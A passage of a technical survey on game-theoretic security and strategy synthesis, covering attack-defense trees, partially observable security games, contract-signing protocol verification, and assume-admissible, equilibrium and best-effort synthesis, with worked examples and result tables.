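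The larger case study is a warehouse that tracks its goods with radio tags. An intruder who wants to remove the tags has to enter the premises, enter the warehouse and evade the cameras. The game has 1,072 states. The best attack succeeds with probability 0.41, so the defender can guarantee that the intruder fails with probability at least 0.59.

The attack's 0.41 probability of success is the product of the intruder's chances of getting through the three phases, which are about 0.82, 0.66 and 0.76 based on the published probabilities. The warehouse has a door with a biometric sensor and a loading door without one, where an intruder succeeds 60% of the time. Even a perfect sensor would therefore lower the intruder's chances only to 0.60 in the second phase and 0.37 overall, so protecting the loading door would help more.

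The defences in this model are free, so the defender uses all of them. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, give both sides costs and compute, for each defence budget, how expensive the defender can make the cheapest successful attack. In their trees, an active defence always works unless the attacker disables it. Suppose using the storeroom's door costs the intruder 50 and using the dock costs 75, and the defender can buy a door sensor for 30 and a dock guard for 40.

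| Defence budget | Best purchase | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| below 30 | nothing | 50 |
| 30 to 69 | sensor | 75 |
| 70 or more | sensor and guard | none works |

Buying only the guard is never worthwhile, because the intruder would still use the door. The algorithm computes such tables from the leaves of the tree up. If several branches share a step, it uses binary decision diagrams instead. It handled randomly generated trees with up to 325 nodes.

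### When the defender sees only part of the attack

People usually have to draw attack trees by hand, but a program can generate an attack graph from a network scan. The graph links each known vulnerability to the access an attacker needs to exploit it and the access the attacker gains. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (Khakpour and Parker, 2022) builds a game from such a graph. Each state of the game records the access the attacker has so far. The attacker chooses each step, which succeeds with some probability. The defender can patch a vulnerability, stop a service or restrict access to it.

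The game is one-sided because the attacker sees everything the defender does, but the defender sees only the attacker's steps that monitoring detects. For example, the defender can easily watch network traffic but may not notice that someone has tampered with a machine's memory.

Khakpour and Parker let defences respond only to events that the defender can see, which avoids having to track what the defender considers possible. They then merge every run of hidden steps with the visible step that follows it. If a hidden step succeeds with probability 0.92 and the next visible one with probability 0.74, the merged step succeeds with probability 0.92 · 0.74 ≈ 0.68. The result is an ordinary game with full information. They prove that PRISM-games finds the same winning defence for this game as for the original, as long as the requirement has no deadline and refers to nothing hidden. The drawback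 is that the defender never acts on a suspicion that a hidden step has taken place.

Their main case study is a network of four machines in which the attacker tries to put one server out of service. They varied how many types of attacker action give the defender a turn to respond. The cost in the table is for a tax authority's system and includes the defences and the damage.

| Types of action that allow a response | States | Guaranteed probability of blocking the attack | Lowest guaranteed cost |
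|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,600 | 0.31 | 732 |
| 4 | 47,000 | 0.67 | 277 |
| 6 | 97,000 | 0.68 | 205 |

Going from two types to four more than doubles the chance of blocking the attack. Going from four to six barely changes that chance but lowers the cost by a quarter, so a defender would buy a different amount of monitoring depending on which column they used.

The synthesised defence also depends on what the organisation values. With the same network and flaws, the strategy for the tax system patches a flaw in the proxy server, while the strategies for an image-hosting site and a hotel booking site leave it unpatched. The hotel strategy also leaves a flaw in the application server unpatched, probably because blocking the traffic that could reach it is cheaper. Khakpour and Parker could only guess at the reason, since a strategy with thousands of states is too large to read through. They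 intend a monitoring program to apply such strategies automatically.

They also scanned a real network of 16 machines and built games from it with up to about 1.4 million states, which took up to two minutes to check. Hiding steps made the games smaller, and hiding four types of action shrank one game from 9.7 million states and transitions to 0.6 million. The largest attack graphs with many defences were still too big to analyse.

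### How large a budget do the defenders need?

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first dedicated model checker for ATL\*, with one version for infinite plays and one for finite plays. Both combine automata with decision diagrams, and the finite version is often faster by several orders of magnitude. On a scheduling benchmark with six processes, the infinite version took 21 seconds, while an existing tool for a fragment of Strategy Logic took about 17 hours.

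In the model used to test the finite version, one attacker threatens five servers and two defenders share a budget. At each step, a defender can monitor a server, remove a malicious process, restore the server from a clean copy or do nothing. Each defensive action uses some of the budget because it slows the system down. Since hidden information would make the problem undecidable, the model keeps full information but restricts the defenders' actions. Each defender has a suspicion level for each server, which changes when monitoring finds evidence, and stronger responses require a higher level.

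A search over budgets from 1 to 20 found the smallest one with which the defenders can ensure F G ¬compromised for a given server within ten steps. This minimum depends on the rule that turns evidence into suspicion. It was 10 for a rule that weighs evidence in proportion, 12 for one that assumes the worst as soon as a serious sign appears, and 14 for two others.

This might not be enough for a real defender. On a play that ends, F G ¬compromised requires only that the server is clean at the last step. The attacker could control the server for most of the play and steal data, which is its aim in this scenario. The condition G ¬compromised would rule this out. The strategy can also use information that real defenders lack. It cannot restore a server without enough suspicion, but it can send a defender to monitor exactly the server where the attacker is. Khakpour and Parker's method prevents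 strategies from using such information, but it handles a narrower class of games.

### Changing the system under attack

Moving-target defence changes a system's configuration while it runs. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) explains that this makes the attacker's knowledge outdated and forces the attacker to keep adapting. Reconfiguration also interrupts services, so the defender wants to reconfigure as little as possible.

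Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues (2025) model this as a game with a budget n in *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models*. At each step, the defender disables some of the moves available from the attacker's current position, with a total cost of at most n. The attacker then makes one of the remaining moves, and the disabled moves become available again.

For example, suppose an attacker on a web server can move to a mail server or a file server, and from either of them to a database. The attacker can also stay put. Disabling either move from the web server costs 2, disabling the move from the mail server to the database costs 3, and disabling the move from the file server to the database costs 5. With a budget of 3 per step, the defender can protect the database by always blocking the move to the file server and, if the attacker reaches the mail server, blocking the move to the database.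 A budget of 2 is not enough, because the defender can then block only one of the two moves from the web server and neither of the moves to the database.

The logic also has clocks, so a requirement can include deadlines. Checking a formula is PSPACE-complete, which is no harder than for TCTL, a standard logic for timed systems without strategies. However, the defender in this game benefits only from closing paths. The game does not represent what the attacker knows, so it leaves out the benefit of making that knowledge out of date.

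### What the probabilities are worth

Aslanyan and colleagues leave estimating realistic probabilities to other research. Khakpour and Parker base their probabilities on the exploitability scores in CVSS, a public scoring system for vulnerabilities, and use 0.8 for ordinary steps such as accessing a service. These scores rank flaws by how easy they are to exploit, but they are not measured success rates. Probability intervals can protect a guarantee against estimation errors, but here there are no repeated trials to set their width.

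These guarantees hold for every choice the attacker can make, but the attacker's skill is a fixed number in the model. Assuming that all of the attacker's own steps succeed shows how much a result depends on that number. In the virus example, the probability of a successful attack then rises only from 0.023 to 0.3 · 0.15 = 0.045, because two defences still have to fail. In the warehouse example it rises from 0.41 to 1, because the main gate, the loading door and one way of disabling the cameras have no defence in the tree. The warehouse guarantee of 0.59 therefore depends entirely on the intruder making mistakes.

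The trees also treat the steps as independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, each of which stops half of all attackers. One attacker in eight succeeds if the steps are independent, but half succeed if the same skilled attackers get past every step, even though the probability for each step is correct in both cases.

An attacker may also do something the model leaves out. Khakpour and Parker note that their method covers only known vulnerabilities. A cautious modeller could let the attacker take over any one machine without needing a known vulnerability, then compute what the defender can still guarantee. This would cover some unknown flaws, but not an attacker who has several. None of these studies tested a synthesised defence against real attackers.

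### Signing a contract with someone you don't trust

Protocols for exchanging messages are easier to model, because the possible messages are known and the analysis often needs no probabilities. When two people sign a contract over a network, neither wants to sign first, since the other could keep the signature and leave. A trusted third party can collect both signatures and hand them out, but then every contract must pass through it. In an optimistic protocol, the signers deal with each other directly and contact the third party only if something goes wrong. Non-repudiation protocols, which are closely related, leave each side with evidence that the other took part.

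Kremer and Raskin (2003), in *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols*, modelled such protocols as games, wrote the requirements in ATL and checked them with a program called Mocha. One way to state fairness for a signer, Alice, is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(Bob has Alice's signature → ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F Alice has Bob's signature).

Whenever Bob has Alice's signature, she must have a strategy for getting his. Timeliness requires that she can always end the protocol for herself. Abuse-freeness requires that no signer can prove to an outsider that they can decide whether the contract goes through. Otherwise, a seller could start a contract with one buyer just to make another raise their offer.

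Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2005), in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing*, used Mocha to find a flaw in Juan Garay and Philip MacKenzie's contract-signing protocol for any number of signers. If three of four signers cheat, one of them can get the honest signer's signature while the honest signer gets nothing. The flaw is in the third party's rules for reversing an earlier decision to abort, which is sometimes necessary with more than two signers.

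Mocha gives no counterexample when an ATL formula fails, so Chadha and colleagues also checked the simpler condition that once Alice has finished, either she has the signed contract or nobody else has her signature. Given timeliness, the two conditions are equivalent, because Alice can always reach a point where she has finished. They replaced the faulty rules, and Mocha found no problem in the new version. Other researchers later found an attack on that version with five or more signers. Mocha checks one number of signers at a time, so a successful check for four does not cover five.

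*Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) proves that in any fair, timely and optimistic contract-signing protocol, a signer who prefers to wait before contacting the third party gives the other signer an advantage, meaning that at some point the other signer can decide the outcome.

A protocol by Olivier Markowitch and Yves Roggeman uses randomness instead of a third party. The sender spreads the exchange over a random number of rounds, and the recipient does not know which message is the last. *Verification and Control of Turn-Based Probabilistic Real-Time Games* (2019) analyses the protocol with PRISM-games. The sender cannot lower the probability that the recipient obtains the information, but can somewhat delay when that happens.

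Chatterjee and Raman (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, synthesised protocols instead of checking existing ones. They found no satisfactory protocol when the participants cooperated towards their objectives, or when each had to achieve their objective whatever the others did, as in the other games here. They succeeded when they required each participant's objective to hold in every run in which the others achieve theirs. This protects against participants who would harm someone else while still achieving their own objectives, but not against those willing to sacrifice them.

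With this requirement, the method rejects a certified-mail protocol with known flaws and accepts a protocol by Kremer and Markowitch. It also led to a new protocol in which both the sender and the recipient can abort. The solutions take quadratic time to compute, and the models are small.

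## Is a guarantee against every opponent too much to ask?

Chatterjee and Raman found no satisfactory contract-signing protocol until they assumed that every signer wanted to achieve their own objective. Planning against every opponent often runs into this problem. Most drivers want to get home, and people drive through junctions all day without accidents, but a self-driving car whose strategy must work against every driver has to allow for one who wants a collision. Either the car becomes so cautious that it hardly ever pulls out of a side road, or no strategy meets the requirement and the algorithm returns nothing.

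Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, call assuming a hostile environment a bold abstraction of reality. They say the assumption is popular because it is simple and because a strategy that wins against an opponent trying to defeat it also wins against an opponent with any other aim.

### Two drivers at a junction

Two cars, A and B, reach a junction at the same moment, and each driver either goes or waits. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

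| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −100, −100 | 3, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A can guarantee at least 0 by waiting. A's best guarantee is 3/104, or about 0.03, which comes from going with probability 1/104. If both drivers plan this way, they will nearly always both wait. Taking turns would give each of them an average of 2.

In return, A needs to know only which moves B can make, not why B would make them. A loses nothing by waiting, whether B is sensible, drunk or trying to crash. Each alternative to worst-case planning adds an assumption about B's behaviour, and its guarantee fails if that assumption is false.

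### Assumptions about the environment

The simplest alternative is to require the system to meet its objective only on plays where the environment meets an objective of its own, as GR(1) specifications do. A can then go, assuming that B never enters an occupied junction. This assumption is reasonable because B can satisfy it whatever A does.

The system can make other assumptions false, as the robot that parks in the warehouse aisle does. Brenguier and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that takes turns with an environment requesting two tasks. The scheduler must run task 1 at its first or second turn after a request, run task 2 at exactly the second turn, and never run both at once. The environment's objective is to request both tasks again and again without repeating a pending request. A scheduler that never runs anything satisfies "if the environment meets its objective, so does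 the scheduler", because the environment must then either repeat a pending request or stop requesting, and both violate its objective.

The loophole closes if the environment has a strategy that meets its objective whatever the system does. The environment has no such strategy here, because it depends on the scheduler to run the tasks.

### Opponents who avoid bad strategies

One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every strategy of the other agents and better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. In assume-admissible synthesis, each agent gets an admissible strategy that achieves its objective against all admissible strategies of the other agents.

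No scheduler can cope with an environment that requests both tasks at every turn, because task 2 would soon fill every slot. But that environment defeats its own objective, and so does one that stops making requests. Both use dominated strategies, since the two sides could succeed together. A simple rule works against the remaining environments. If both requests arrive together, the scheduler runs task 1 at once and task 2 at the next turn. Otherwise it runs each task at the second turn after its request.

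To find such strategies, the algorithm sorts the states into three classes for each agent: those from which the agent can force a win, those from which it cannot win even with everyone's help, and those in between. An admissible strategy never moves to a worse class. If the play stays in the middle class and the agent is not winning, the strategy must also keep giving the others chances to help it win. These conditions turn the problem into an ordinary game against all opponents. Solving it takes polynomial time if every objective is to visit certain states infinitely often. For more general conditions on which states recur, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

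Any admissible winning strategy for the scheduler also works with any admissible winning strategy for the environment, so two companies could write the two programs without agreeing on details. Brenguier and colleagues contrast this with a solution that several other rules accept. In that solution, both sides follow one exact sequence of requests and tasks and sabotage each other after any deviation, which would be strange behavior for an operating system and a device driver.

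At the junction, admissibility helps much less. Suppose B could also park across the junction, which would give B −5 and A −2 whatever A does. Waiting is always better for B than parking, so A can ignore parking, and A's guarantee from waiting rises from −2 back to 0. But going and waiting are both admissible for B, so A still has to allow for either. The method also requires A to know B's objective, and it does not cover mistakes by B.

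### Opponents in equilibrium

Bruyère compares a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy, to a contract that nobody wants to break as long as the others keep it. The junction has two Nash equilibria without randomisation, one where A goes and B waits and one where B goes and A waits. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, both go and they crash. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 3/104. Each driver's expected payoff is then 3/104, exactly what they could guarantee without assuming anything about the other driver, and they crash about once in 1,200 encounters.

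A traffic light solves the selection problem by telling one driver to go and the other to wait. Neither gains by disobeying as long as the other obeys. Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as the correlated equilibrium. A fair light gives each driver an average payoff of 2. But a light that is always green for A is also a correlated equilibrium, so someone still has to choose which light to use. Both drivers must also be able to see it.

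The order of moves matters too. If A decides first and B sees the decision, B can threaten to go regardless. Waiting is then A's best reply, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if A did go, B would do better to brake, so the threat is not credible. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. In this game, A then goes and gets a payoff of 3, but only if B does brake.

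This advice depends heavily on B's reliability. If B fails to brake with probability ε, going is worth 3 − 103ε to A on average, while waiting is worth 1 because B then goes. Going is therefore worse once ε exceeds about 2%. Going is also wrong if A has misjudged B's payoffs, for example because B drives a heavy lorry and would rather risk a collision than stop.

Players acting together can upset an equilibrium that none of them could upset alone. In an example from *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025), two people earn money only if both sign a document. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither to sign, since one signature alone achieves nothing, but both would gain if both signed. For protocols between people who don't trust each other, Brice proposes the strong secure equilibrium, in which no coalition can harm another player without also harming one of its own members.

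Rational synthesis builds these ideas into the search for a strategy. The system commits to a strategy, and the other agents settle into an equilibrium given that strategy. In the weaker version, the system's objective must hold in one such equilibrium, so someone must persuade the other agents to adopt it. In the stronger version, at least one equilibrium must exist and the objective must hold in all of them. Brice notes that subgame-perfect equilibria may not exist when agents care about long-run averages, so he also studies responses that are as close to an equilibrium as possible.

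Equilibria can be harder to compute than worst-case guarantees. In a turn-based stochastic game with rewards only at the end, an algorithm can always find the best expected payoff that one player can guarantee. But no algorithm can decide, for every such game with many players, whether some Nash equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff within a given range. In games without chance, the corresponding problem for subgame-perfect equilibria is decidable, and in fact NP-complete, when the objectives are parity conditions or long-run averages.

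### Learning an equilibrium

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, from October 2026, looks for equilibria when the transition probabilities are unknown. Each agent has an LTLf task and a required probability of completing it. The method has three stages:

1. It translates each task into a finite automaton, and an agent earns a reward of 1 if its automaton accepts at the end of an episode. The expected reward is then the probability of completing the task.
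2. All the agents learn at the same time by playing many episodes.
3. With the strategies fixed, 1,000 new episodes give each agent's success rate to within about 0.04 with 95% confidence. To test stability, the program trains one agent further while the others stay fixed, and measures how much that agent gains.

The target is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than 0.05 by deviating. One of the learning methods, Nash-Q, stores a value for every combination of state and joint action. It provably converges to an equilibrium, but only if it keeps trying all the combinations and small errors in the values don't make it jump between equilibria with different payoffs. It finished only one of the eight test games within 96 hours. The other methods are faster but have no general guarantee of convergence.

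The table gives the results for the best learner on each game, averaged over five training runs.

| Game | Agents' tasks | Required probabilities | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, two players | guard keeps intruder out; intruder gets in | 0.1; 0.75 | 0.979; 0.020 |
| Pursuit, three players | the same, with two intruders | 0.5; 0.1; 0.1 | 0.011; 0.975; 0.975 |
| Capture, two players | guard catches intruder; intruder escapes | 0.3; 0.5 | 0.000; 1.000 |
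| Capture, three players | the same, with two intruders | 0.05; 0.8; 0.8 | 0.030; 0.969; 0.969 |
| Coins | each collects their own colour first | 0.4; 0.4 | 0.507; 0.503 |
| Stag hunt | both settle into cooperating | 0.9; 0.9 | 1.000; 1.000 |
| Harvest | each gets an apple without being hit by another player's beam | 0.8; 0.7; 0.3; 0.2 | 0.817; 0.608; 0.001; 0.005 |
| Territory | each claims land first | 0.25; 0.2 | 0.923; 0.054 |

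In the paper's headline result, the most successful agent completes its task with probability above 0.9 in six of the eight games. The paper's definition of success requires only one chosen agent to reach its threshold. All the agents reach theirs in only two games, coins and the stag hunt.

The two-player capture game shows how weak the evidence for stability is. The guard cannot meet its requirement of 0.3, because the intruder can hold the guard's chances to about 0.13. But the guard can guarantee about 0.13 by playing well, and the learned strategies give it 0. It could gain about 0.13 by switching, far more than the tolerance of 0.05, so these strategies are not the equilibrium the method was meant to find. The stability test still reported a possible gain of 0.000, because further training did not find the better strategy. The paper warns that small scores do not establish stability,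 and it puts the margin of error for a 32-episode test at about 0.5.

### When full success is impossible

One can also allow for a hostile opponent but ask for less than a guarantee. A best-effort strategy is an admissible strategy for a single objective, with no assumption about the environment's objective. If the agent can force success from its current position, the strategy does so. Otherwise it keeps success possible for as long as it can, but guarantees nothing against a hostile opponent. For example, a robot facing a door that someone else controls would keep trying the door instead of going home. Such a strategy always exists, and Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin showed in 2021 that finding one is no harder in the worst case than ordinary LTLf synthesis.

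An agent with several goals can often guarantee only some of them. To find all the combinations it can guarantee, the program of Weinhuber and colleagues adds one yes/no variable per goal to the symbolic description of the game. It starts from the condition that, for every goal i, "if goal i is in the set, the current state satisfies goal i", and then works backwards as for a single goal. If the condition holds for a set of goals, it also holds for every subset, so the program never has to list the subsets. In a small example, the agent can guarantee goals 1 and 2, or goals 2 and 3, but not 1 and 3 together. For the starting state, the program returns the short formula "not goal 1 or not goal 3".

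The comparison was with a program that tries the sets one at a time and skips any set that contains an impossible one.

| Family of games | Goals | States | All sets at once | One set at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 5 | 373,920 | 4.7 s | 61 s |
| Nested "until" | 10 | 60 million | 563 s | 2,640 s |
| Repeated "next" | 7 | 105 million | 612 s | 4,925 s |
| Robot navigation | 17 | 101 million | 1,003 s | 2,813 s |

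Weinhuber and colleagues report speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude, but the only speed-up above a hundredfold was on a game with 16 states. On the games that took the older approach more than a minute, their method was between 1.6 and 13 times as fast.

Choosing a set of goals in advance is not always best. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should visit five rooms. One path certainly leads to room 1. On the other, the environment sets a switch that sends the robot either to rooms 2 and 3 or to rooms 4 and 5. If the robot has to name its goals beforehand, it can guarantee only room 1. If only the number of rooms counts, it should take the second path, which guarantees two.

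The robot can do still better by reacting to what happens. Once it has visited room 2, it may be able to continue to rooms 4 and 5 instead of room 3, for a total of three. A strategy that only guarantees the original two rooms might not take this route. Cao and colleagues compute, for every state, the highest total the robot can still guarantee from there, and their strategy always chooses moves that secure it. They first find the states from which the robot can guarantee the highest total, then add those from which it can guarantee the next highest, and so on. The computation grows linearly with the size of the game.

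The methods were tested on 1,145 unrealisable specifications from the SYNTCOMP competition, each with 2 to 50 parts. Within a limit of five minutes per specification, choosing the goals in advance solved 1,060 and maximising the total solved 1,005. The two versions that also react to the environment solved about as many as maximising the total, 1,006 and 1,008. Maximising the total guaranteed more than choosing in advance on only 16 specifications.

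Counting goals can also be dangerous, since a robot might give up "never collide" to gain two deliveries. Users can give the goals different weights, but it is safer to fix a set of goals that the strategy must always guarantee and maximise the rest. Cao and colleagues show how to combine their methods to do this.

### A floor and a better average

Beyond-worst-case synthesis, which Bruyère, Filiot, Randour and Raskin introduced in 2014, applies the same idea to numerical payoffs. The user supplies a game and a probabilistic model of how the opponent usually behaves. The strategy must guarantee a minimum payoff against every opponent and achieve a higher expected payoff against the usual one.

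In the running example, taking the stairs at once guarantees 0.7 but gives up the chance that the opponent opens the corridor door, which would raise the robot's probability of success to 0.9. Suppose the opponent usually opens the door half the time, and the trip must never last more than 7 minutes. Each failed attempt at the corridor takes 2 minutes and the stairs take 1, so the robot can try the corridor three times before taking the stairs. Its probability of success is then

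0.875 · 0.9 + 0.125 · 0.7 = 0.875

against the usual opponent, and still at least 0.7 against any other. Both strategies have the same worst case, so an algorithm that considers only the worst case has no reason to prefer the better one.

For long-run averages, the strategy can pursue the higher expected payoff for a fixed number of steps and then check the running total. If the total is too low, it switches to the worst-case strategy until it has made up the loss. The algorithm takes polynomial time apart from solving ordinary mean-payoff games, which Lu and colleagues have now shown can also be solved in polynomial time. But the controller may need a great deal of memory because it has to keep track of the total.

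If the model of the usual opponent is wrong, the robot loses only the improvement. If the opponent never opens the door, the robot wastes 6 minutes and then takes the stairs as before. An equilibrium strategy for car A has no such protection, because A has already entered the junction when B fails to brake. Floors do not fully answer the objection, because they help only where some strategy guarantees an acceptable minimum. A car that must never collide with anyone, however the other drivers behave, may still be unable to leave the side road.
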